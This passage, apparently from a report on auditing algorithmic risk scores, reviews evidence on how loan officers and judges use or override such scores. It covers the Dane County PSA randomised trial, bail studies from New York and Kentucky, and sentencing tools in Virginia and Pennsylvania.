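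This comparison is fair only if the officers get similar applications. The Chinese lender assigned applications at random, which makes differences between officers easier to interpret. A lender that sends difficult files to its senior staff should expect them to override the score more often, so the auditor would need to compare files with similar scores and circumstances. Small samples are also a problem, because an officer's refusal of two out of five group B applicants may just be due to chance.

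Officers can also override a score so consistently that their discretion is unnecessary. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans for which managers could adjust a scorecard's risk rating. The managers changed the ratings substantially, but fairly simple machine-learning models could reproduce their choices with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Some of the changes corrected for differences between industries that the scorecard handled badly. A lender could build such corrections into the scorecard, where an overseer can test them. The study also found idiosyncratic differences between ratings, and these deserve more of an auditor's time.

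### Following the loans

Later defaults can show whether officers had information the model lacked. Suppose a lender's officers approved 500 applicants below the cut-off over three years, and the model had estimated that 20 per cent of them would default. If only 60 did, or 12 per cent, the officers chose much better than someone picking low scorers at random.

The 500 loans still lost the lender €40,000, assuming a loss of €8,000 on each default and a gain of €1,000 on each repaid loan. The true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 15 per cent, so the auditor can't be sure that such overrides lose money, but the lender has no clear reason to encourage more of them. Officers may also have reduced the risk by approving smaller loans than the applicants wanted. The auditor should compare loans on similar terms before crediting the officers with spotting better borrowers.

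Default rates can also suggest unequal treatment. If 6 per cent of loans approved below the cut-off default in group B, compared with 15 per cent in group A, the officers may have demanded stronger evidence from group B. The averages don't prove this, because the two groups may contain different mixes of safe and risky borrowers, but the auditor would have good reason to compare the files.

The 48 applicants in group B who were refused despite scoring above the cut-off have no repayment records, so the lender can't use those records to check whether the refusals were justified. It could instead approve a random sample of such applicants, as it would to test a model's own refusals. Suppose it approves 200 and the model predicts ten defaults. If 30 default, the officers had noticed a real risk, but if about ten do, they had been turning away good customers.

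## Testing whether a risk score improves judges' decisions

A court can test a risk score by choosing at random which cases come with one. It can't release defendants at random to see who commits a crime, the way a lender can approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a test of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The trial covered bail decisions, in which judges chose whether to demand money before releasing people who had been arrested but not yet convicted of the new charges. As far as Imai, Jiang and colleagues knew when they wrote *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), it was the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores with real judges.

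### The hearing and the score

In Dane County, people still in custody after an arrest appear before a court commissioner, a judicial officer whom most of the research papers call a judge. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The commissioner's main choice was between a signature bond, which let the defendant leave on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which required a deposit before release. This choice did not fully determine who went free, because some defendants paid the bail and left, while some with signature bonds stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

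The PSA is an interpretable model that uses nine facts about a defendant:

- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending
- any earlier misdemeanour conviction
- any earlier felony conviction
- any earlier violent conviction
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

The PSA does not use race or gender. Each fact adds a published number of points, so anyone can work out a score by hand, whereas Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighted his record. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines these with local policy and resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

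Court staff calculated the score in every case but printed it only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and Imai and colleagues report that prosecutors could not see which number came next, so they could not choose which group a case went into. When the score was printed, the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each got a copy. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers might mention the defendant's job, family or earlier convictions.

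One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings, so the trial is largely a test of how he used the tool. He told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the score for the risk of missing court and the facts behind it. He paid less attention to the recommendation, partly because he doubted that it was based on evidence.

### Comparing errors that nobody can count

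In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) treat a decision as wrong if it gives a signature bond to someone whom police then arrest for a new crime, or cash bail to someone who would not have been arrested on a signature bond. The court can count only the first kind of error, because it never observes what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem). The commissioner's error rate is therefore unknown both with and without the score, but randomisation still makes it possible to estimate the difference between the two rates.

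For each group, let *a* be the share of all defendants who got a signature bond and were then arrested again, and *b* the share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. The court observes both. Let *x* be the share who got cash bail but would have behaved on a signature bond, which it never observes. The error rate is then:

error rate = a + x

Now let *g* be the share of defendants who would behave if everyone got a signature bond. Some of them did get one, and the rest got cash bail, so g = b + x. That means x can be replaced by g − b:

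error rate = a + g − b

This still contains an unknown, g. But case numbers decided who went into each group, so apart from chance, g is the same in both. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's makes it disappear:

change in error rate = (a with score − a without) − (b with score − b without)

The court's records contain every quantity left in the formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper has a sign error in one step of this argument, but their theorem is correct and matches the formula here.

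Imai and colleagues published counts that show how it works. The counts cover 1,891 people from the first year of the trial and include only each person's first case.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (a) | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (b) | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |
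| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Any number of the cash bail decisions could have been mistakes. Without the score, the error rate could therefore be anywhere from 22 to 48 per cent, and with it from 21 to 47 per cent. The difference is much easier to pin down:

(21.31 − 22.38) − (53.06 − 52.39) = −1.74

The commissioner's error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower with the score, whether 70 or 60 per cent of defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. The rates without and with the score were 39.99 and 38.25 per cent in the first case, and 29.99 and 28.25 per cent in the second.

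A gap this small could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the score on the error rate runs from 9 percentage points lower to 5.5 points higher.

The formula weights the two kinds of error equally. If a county considers needless bail twice as bad as a release followed by an arrest, it can double the second bracket, which gives a weighted improvement of 2.4 points.

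### What could spoil the comparison

Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the trial's design guarantees the assumptions behind this method. That claim seems too strong, given how the hearings worked. Random assignment looks sound, since the two groups had similar backgrounds. But the method also requires the score to affect defendants' behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail.

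It could have had another effect in at least two ways. Defendants attended their hearings, and Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner ordinarily mentioned the printout when announcing the decision. If he forgot, a court employee often brought it up. Someone who hears that they are high risk might behave differently. According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county also told defendants that they were in a study, though this matters less if both groups heard the same thing.

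Supervision is a more serious concern. Dane County's pretrial office monitored some of the people released, with check-ins by phone or in person. If the commissioner had not set a level of supervision, the office used the level the framework recommended in cases with a printout and its own judgement in the others. Suppose the framework's levels worked better and raised the share of people who would behave, g, by two points in the group with scores. The two values of g would no longer cancel, and the calculation would count two points that came from supervision as the commissioner's accuracy. A court planning a similar trial could avoid this by setting supervision the same way for both groups.

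The third assumption is that a score in one case does not affect decisions in others. Hanson said that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the PSA partly influenced his decisions in those cases as well, and the trial would understate its effect. Giving printouts to some commissioners and not others would prevent this, but a county where one person hears most cases can't do that.

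Even if all the assumptions hold, the method uses a narrow definition of a correct decision. It counts cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond, even if they would have committed the same crime after paying bail. Imai and colleagues tried to separate people whom a stricter decision would stop from people who would offend anyway, but this requires stronger assumptions.

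### How the commissioner's decisions changed

The 2025 paper uses the same 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial. In an earlier version with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report how many times the commissioner and the PSA recommendation agreed.

| Commissioner's decision | PSA recommendation | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
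| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Agreement | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement rose by about 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would readily explain. But the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation in seven cases out of ten even when he didn't see it. An auditor who had only the right-hand column might conclude that he followed the tool three quarters of the time, although it changed far fewer decisions than that. An ordinary override log lacks the baseline that the group without scores provides.

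The commissioner gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so he was not simply becoming stricter or more lenient. The score seems to have led him to demand cash from some people he would otherwise have released on a signature, and to do the reverse for others.

These changes did not clearly improve his decisions. In the 2025 paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall error rate, in releases followed by an arrest, or in needless cash bail, either for all defendants or separately for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. The 2024 version reports the same for missed court dates and violent crime. Missed court dates matter because Wisconsin law lets a commissioner set the amount of bail only to make sure that the defendant returns to court, so measuring new crime alone would have meant evaluating his decisions partly against the wrong goal.

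A finding of no significant gain doesn't rule out a modest one. If the score changed 5.6 per cent of decisions and every change corrected a mistake, a trial of this size would still have only about one chance in three of detecting the improvement, based on the simple calculation above. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics, which should improve that chance somewhat, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. Even so, the trial is much stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

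### The final results

Ben-Michael and colleagues had only interim data, so they present their findings as an illustration of the method. The trial's final report covers all 30 months, with a two-year follow-up. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They again found modest changes in decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent got signature bonds when the printout was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. A larger share getting bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference.

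These changes had no detectable effect on what happened next. A new crime followed in 28 per cent of cases with a printout and 27 per cent of those without. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. These comparisons are of outcomes rather than errors, so they don't depend on the method's narrow definition of a correct decision, but they do include any effect of supervision.

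Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. First, the PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail conditions may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail. If the score changed 56 decisions in every 1,000, and 5 per cent of those people responded to bail, it would alter the behaviour of about three people. Some decisions became stricter and others more lenient, so these effects would partly cancel out.

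Hanson had expected a different result. In December 2019, before Hanson had seen any results, Greiner asked him what he would say if the printout had no effect on missed court dates, crime or time in jail. "I'd be astonished," Hanson replied. He thought the PSA was the best tool he had and that it improved his decisions. His confidence is no better evidence of a tool's effect than the Loomis judge's statement that COMPAS had made no difference.

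The county also acted before the results were available. Clark-Bernhardt announced that from 3 January 2020 the county would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. That ended the comparison, because there was no longer a group without scores.

### What the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA set bail by itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still work out a range for how the PSA would have performed alone, because they knew its recommendation in every case.

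In 659 of the 943 cases without a printout, the PSA's recommendation matched the commissioner's decision, so only the other 284 affect the comparison. In 195 of these, the commissioner gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail. The court knows whether these people were arrested again. If, for example, 60 were and 135 were not, following the PSA would have avoided 60 of the commissioner's mistakes and added 135 new ones, a net increase of 75.

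In the other 89 cases, the commissioner demanded cash, but following the PSA would have meant a signature bond. Nobody knows how these defendants would have behaved on signature bonds. Following the PSA would have produced 14 fewer errors overall than the commissioner made if all 89 had stayed out of trouble, and 164 more if none had. Combining the two groups narrows this range, because the commissioner gave signature bonds to some kinds of defendant more often in one group than in the other.

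In the real data, the PSA alone would have been harsher than the commissioner, with clearly more needless cash bail. It would have recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of all cases, while he demanded it in 25 per cent. The evidence on total errors is less clear. For new crime, the commissioner was clearly better overall only if one needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by an arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe this as counting the two errors about equally, which is a loose description of a ratio of 1.78. At lower weights the comparison is inconclusive, though the PSA was not clearly better at any weight they tried. For violent crime, the commissioner was clearly better at any weight above 0.35.

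They also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too chose cash bail needlessly more often than the commissioner did. This is a weak test of what AI could do here, because the model was an early one and was not trained on local outcomes.

It might be best to show judges the PSA only in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for a rule for when to show it and found that the PSA helped only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Following that rule would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

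### The promise of a simulation

The best-known case for algorithms in bail decisions looks far more encouraging. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past New York City cases and simulated letting it decide whom to jail. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, that "crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court.

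Kleinberg and colleagues did not have risk scores assigned at random, but New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 of a similar 100. The lenient judge's records help to show how the 20 defendants whom only that judge would release behave when free. For the ten whom even the lenient judge would jail, the researchers had to try different assumptions about how they would behave.

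The simulated gains came largely from consistency. Strict judges picked the additional defendants they jailed from across the whole range of risk, rather than jailing the next riskiest people. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and treating low-risk people with serious charges as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual approach more consistently.

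Rambachan's later analysis of the same data supports part of this. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether the algorithm should make every decision depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

The New York and Dane County results are compatible. The New York model was more complex than the PSA, and the simulation compared jail with release, while the Dane County study compared cash bail with a signature bond. More importantly, the simulation assumed that the model's recommendations were always followed. In Dane County, the commissioner could ignore the PSA's recommendation, and usually did when it differed from the commissioner's own judgment.

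Suppose a tool disagrees with 300 of a judge's 1,000 unaided decisions, and is right in 190 of those cases and wrong in 110. If the tool decided alone, it would make 80 fewer errors than the judge. But if the judge sees its advice and changes only 56 decisions, with the same mix of right and wrong, errors would fall by about 15. If half of the changes are wrong, errors would not fall. A trial like Dane County's would need about 90,000 cases to have a good chance of detecting a reduction of 15 errors per 1,000. The county had roughly 2,260 eligible arrests in the trial's first year, and at that rate it would take about 40 years to collect enough cases.

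### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between how well a tool predicts (predictive validity), whether it predicts better than a person (AI-versus-human), and whether people make better decisions with its advice (AI-plus-human). A tool that does well on one of these may not do well on the next.

Most evidence on risk tools is about how well they predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. The tools scored between 64 and 73 per cent on the ranking measure that Coots and colleagues used for loans, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Results from one place may not hold in another. Policy Research examined 4,570 cases in Pennington County, South Dakota, and found that the PSA's score for missing court was a poor predictor. An overseer should therefore ask for a local check, even if the tool has done well elsewhere.

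Whether a tool does better than a person depends partly on the information each has. The commissioner in Dane County could read the police account and hear about the defendant's job and family, none of which the PSA uses. He might also be tired, or swayed by how someone looked in court. Laboratory studies often remove the difference in information by showing volunteers the same few facts that the algorithm uses, which makes the comparison cleaner but less like a courtroom.

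A tool that predicts better than the judge can still fail to help, because the judge may ignore it, follow it in the wrong cases, or already know the information it provides. Hanson said that the PSA used most of the factors he already considered important, which may be why his own judgment so often matched it before he saw it. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people with an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but much less accurately than the algorithm alone.

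Publishing the PSA's points lets an overseer check a defendant's score, and following up released defendants gives some idea of how well the scores predict. Neither could have shown that seeing the score would change about one in 18 of the commissioner's decisions, or whether those changes were improvements. The overseer needs cases in which the commissioner did not see the score to find that out.

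Withholding risk scores at random in a sentencing court would show whether the scores change sentences on average, but not whether they reduce errors. The Dane County method requires a choice between two options and a single outcome that shows which was right. Judges usually have more than two possible sentences to choose from, and there is usually no single outcome that shows which sentence was right.

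## Studying when judges depart from a risk score

Courts can count how often judges depart from a risk score, but whether a departure was a mistake depends on what the judge was supposed to decide. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large US city where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. A judge there who releases riskier people than they would have by following the score has done the job less well.

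Sentencing also serves purposes such as punishment and deterrence, as the court in Loomis noted. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old thief and a 45-year-old thief with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, but give the younger one a shorter sentence because teenagers seem less to blame. Data on reoffending can't show that this was wrong, but researchers can still study how a score changed sentences and whether crime or incarceration fell afterwards.

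### Virginia's diversion recommendation

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a points-based score to help choose them. From July 2002, courts across the state used the score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and faced jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. A probation officer or prosecutor added up the points. If the total fell below a cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the judge could ignore. Alternative punishment meant probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter term in jail.

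Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. An earlier version with the same title (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes two comparisons behind these findings.

The first compares people just below the cut-off with people just above it, as Khoei did with car loans. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Even so, judges followed only 44 per cent of the diversion recommendations.

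Some of those refusals may have had little to do with the defendant. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, includes a survey that found Virginia judges divided over the use of risk assessment in sentencing. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews, found that use of the score depended partly on whether the community had alternative programmes, such as drug treatment, where a judge could send someone.

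For the second comparison, Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by taking the change in sentences after July 2002 for defendants who qualified for the score and subtracting the change for those who did not. Incarceration of the nonviolent offenders stayed about the same. Sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest. The state had introduced the score only to divert people, but judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to be stricter.

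In Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published paper, the share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, from a base of about 12 per cent. Locking up riskier people and releasing safer ones should have reduced reoffending. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.9, so a large improvement is very unlikely. Counting the three years from release instead gives a clearer rise of 1.6 points.

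One possible reason is that reoffending is hard to predict among people this similar. The score ranked a reoffender as riskier than a non-reoffender 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a much more complex model with additional data, including race, and it reached only 59.1 per cent. Virginia therefore gave up little accuracy by using a score that anyone could add up. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac also found that the score's influence seemed to fade over time, which they took as a sign that judges did not find it useful.

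### Leniency to young defendants

Being under 30 added 13 points to a Virginia defendant's risk score, more than the nine points added for five or more past jail or prison terms. Many judges seem to have disagreed with that weighting. The *Online Appendix* compares defendants with the same risk score, after adjusting for the guideline sentence, the judge and a second prediction of risk. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than those of older defendants.

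Stevenson and Doleac connect this to a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency. The pattern could also arise if judges gave age no weight. Suppose two defendants each have 30 points, but 13 of the younger one's points come from age, while all of the older one's come from a criminal record and unemployment. A judge who looked mainly at the record would give the younger defendant a shorter sentence without intending to be lenient. In either case, the judge may have understood the risk correctly.

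This makes it harder to interpret simulations in which algorithms greatly reduce crime, such as the one based on New York bail cases. If judges knowingly release some risky young people, their decisions look like bad predictions in a simulation that measures only crime. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason, even in bail cases, where the law doesn't officially allow such leniency.

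### Racial differences in departures

After the same adjustments, Black defendants in Virginia received sentences about 13 per cent longer than other defendants with the same score. Race, unlike youth, can't be a legitimate reason to change a sentence. But the figure doesn't directly measure discrimination, because the judge may have known relevant facts missing from the data.

The score did not use race, but in the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Past incarceration, employment and marital status accounted for much of the difference.

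They found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in sentencing across the state as a whole, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But the gap grew in the courts where the score seemed to influence sentences most. Part of that growth came from the scores, and part came from judges being more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. An overseer who examined only the score or only the judges would have missed one of these causes.

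### What strict adherence would have changed

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. They concluded that incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences.

How much less depends on what diversion means in practice, and the *Online Appendix* includes four versions. If every low-risk defendant avoided both jail and prison, the share of eligible defendants incarcerated would fall by 19 percentage points. In another version, low-risk defendants facing prison get a year in jail instead, and everyone above the cut-off gets the average sentence for their score and guideline range. The share incarcerated would then rise by 5 points, though sentences would still be shorter overall. In all four versions, defendants under 23 would do worse relative to older ones, and using the score would widen the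 gap in incarceration by 8 to 16 points, compared with about 4 when judges were free to depart from it.

By departing from the score, judges therefore prevented some of the reduction in punishment that Virginia wanted, and protected some young people from harsher punishment based on their scores. Researchers can estimate both effects, but the legislature should decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

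### A score that Pennsylvania judges ignored

Pennsylvania introduced its own sentencing tool in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered one. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

The tool gives each defendant up to 18 points for factors such as age and past convictions, then sorts defendants into low, typical and high risk. It suggests that judges seek more information about low-risk and high-risk defendants, usually by ordering a background report, but does not recommend sentences. The reports were meant to help judges find people suitable for an alternative to prison.

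Pruss found that distrust of algorithms did not explain the judges' behaviour, since even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool. One reason for the behaviour was that counties already had their own customs about when to order background reports. Another was that information about the tool was poorly communicated to judges.

After critics warned that the tool would reinforce racial bias, the commission had also dropped its most disputed features one by one, removing much of what might have made it informative. An earlier version showed the judge the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version shows only "NA" for most risk levels and "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, so a judge who sees the second message can't tell from it which of the two the defendant is.

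Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and they probably knew more about risk tools than most judges. But the commission's early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing. Pennsylvania law still requires a risk assessment tool, according to the 2026 text in Counsel Stack's *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool's accuracy and fairness in 2019, before its launch. Their projections of its effects wrongly assumed that judges would follow it every time. An auditor who now compared Pennsylvania sentences with the risk categories would overstate how often judges depart from the tool, because many of the apparent departures would come from judges who had never seen the categories.

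### Comparing bail judges with the score

Because bail has a narrower purpose, Angelova and colleagues could also examine whether judges' departures made decisions worse. They studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts the scores did not use, such as details of the charge or signs of mental illness. Judges generally decided from the report alone, then announced the result at a hearing that usually took less than five minutes.

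The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. These figures don't measure how well the judges spotted risk. A judge might agree with the score about who is riskiest but want to release more people than it recommends. To set such preferences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) would have followed from releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest scores instead.

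The judge detained some of those low scorers, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. As in the New York study, the researchers could use the records of more lenient judges, because people arrested at the same time and place were assigned a judge effectively at random.

Here is an invented example of what three judges did with defendants, limited to the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

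| | Share of low scorers released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 12% |
| Judge B | 90% | 14% |
| Judge C | 95% | 15% |
| Extended to full release | 100% | 16% |

Misconduct rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points more that a judge releases. If the score made the decisions, everyone in the group would be released, and extending the trend to a 100 per cent release rate gives a misconduct rate of 16 per cent. A judge who released 80 per cent of all defendants, including some with high scores, and had a misconduct rate of 18 per cent would have done 2 points worse than the score.

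The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-offs. On average, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than the score would have produced at the same release rates. The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden the score at random.

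The method relies on extending the line correctly, which is easier when some judges release nearly everyone in the group. It also assumes that judges were trying to prevent misconduct. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime. The results were also similar within age groups, so leniency to the young doesn't seem to explain them. The Wisconsin trial found no clear advantage for the score, but the commissioner there also heard from the lawyers.

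The estimates are too imprecise to single out individual judges. Judges in the study released about 500 people each on average. If 18 per cent of the 500 people a judge releases miss court or are arrested again, that judge's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 21 per cent. An overseer can learn from such a study that most judges' overrides do harm, but cannot fairly use it to discipline the judge in the example.

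### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their advantage seems to have come from facts that the score did not use. Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts behind the score. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, which suggests that the other facts mostly distracted them.

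A survey of the judges supports this. When ranking what mattered in setting money bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. In their actual decisions, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from the officer who prepared the report. They also became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after a defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

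The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These patterns are only suggestive, because judges were not randomly assigned to different ways of thinking. But they point to changes a court could try, such as putting reliable information about a defendant's finances in the report and training judges to use it.

### The same score with a recommendation added

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk score behind it. Kentucky judges heard over the phone whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk, and then set bail. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the scoring method stayed the same.

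A score of 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. According to the points table in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, a pending case added seven points, while a missed court date, a past misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two each. A defendant with all four would score 13, and a past felony conviction would add the one point needed to reach high risk.

Before the law, judges were already more lenient just below this line, by about 6.5 percentage points, partly because they heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points, so the recommendation seems to have added about 6.2 points. For comparison, only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 were getting bail without money. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for this,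 the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in these marginal cases.

The recommendation also affected cases in which the risk was obviously low. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. The judges can hardly have needed the recommendation to know that these defendants posed little risk.

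Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame for mistakes. A release that ends in a crime is a visible mistake, unlike a needless detention. Suppose a judge considers a release that goes wrong five times as bad as keeping someone in jail. She will release people only if their risk is below one in five. If being able to say she followed the legislature's recommendation halves the blame, she will release people with a risk of up to two in five, even though her estimate of each person's risk hasn't changed.

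The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and although a few words were enough, some may have followed it to avoid the trouble. Others may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes.

Evidence from a separate Virginia tool for sex offenders gives some support to the idea of reduced blame. The tool could raise the maximum sentence under the guidelines but not lower it. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found that after it was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. They suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score.

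### Who received the leniency in Kentucky

Pruss cites earlier research finding that Kentucky judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. This widened the racial gap in releases, and total releases did not rise. The lack of a rise need not contradict Albright, since some defendants spared bail would have paid it and gone free anyway. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, a US legal organisation, researchers likewise found little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia, and very large differences in how closely judges followed the tools.

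Those differences can produce a racial gap even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, a tool might recommend leniency for 2,000 defendants in two counties, half of them Black and half white. The first county has 800 of the white defendants and 200 of the Black ones, and its judges follow 60 per cent of recommendations. The second has the other 200 white and 800 Black defendants, and its judges follow 30 per cent. Overall, 54 per cent of the white defendants and 36 per cent of the Black defendants get lenient bail.

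Stevenson and Doleac say that regional differences of this kind explain much of the increase in racial disparity that bail studies have found. An overseer should therefore compare defendants within each county, and then before each judge, to find the source of a gap. A gap between counties still affects defendants, but retraining individual judges to treat them equally would not close it.

### What to collect from a court

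Researchers should first collect a copy of exactly what the judge saw. In Pennsylvania, this copy would show that judges did not receive the risk category. The court should store the score, the category and the recommendation separately and record the date when any of them changes, because Kentucky's recommendation altered decisions while the scoring stayed the same.

The overseer also needs to know who effectively made the decision. Stevenson and Doleac report that about 88 per cent of felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and many plea deals specified a sentence. Prosecutors could see the score while negotiating, so an apparent departure by the judge may have been the prosecutor's choice. Only about 70 per cent of defendants who seemed to qualify for a score had one, partly because staff were less likely to calculate it when a deal had already fixed the sentence. A court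 should also record cases without a score and why the score is missing.

Reasons for departures can just as easily go unrecorded. Virginia judges had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but a recommendation for diversion only added an option to the existing range. A judge could therefore reject diversion and choose an ordinary prison sentence within that range without explaining why. On a better form, judges would record why they rejected diversion and whether a suitable programme had a place available. In Kentucky, judges could give "flight risk" as their only reason, which leaves an auditor unable to tell which fact worried them.

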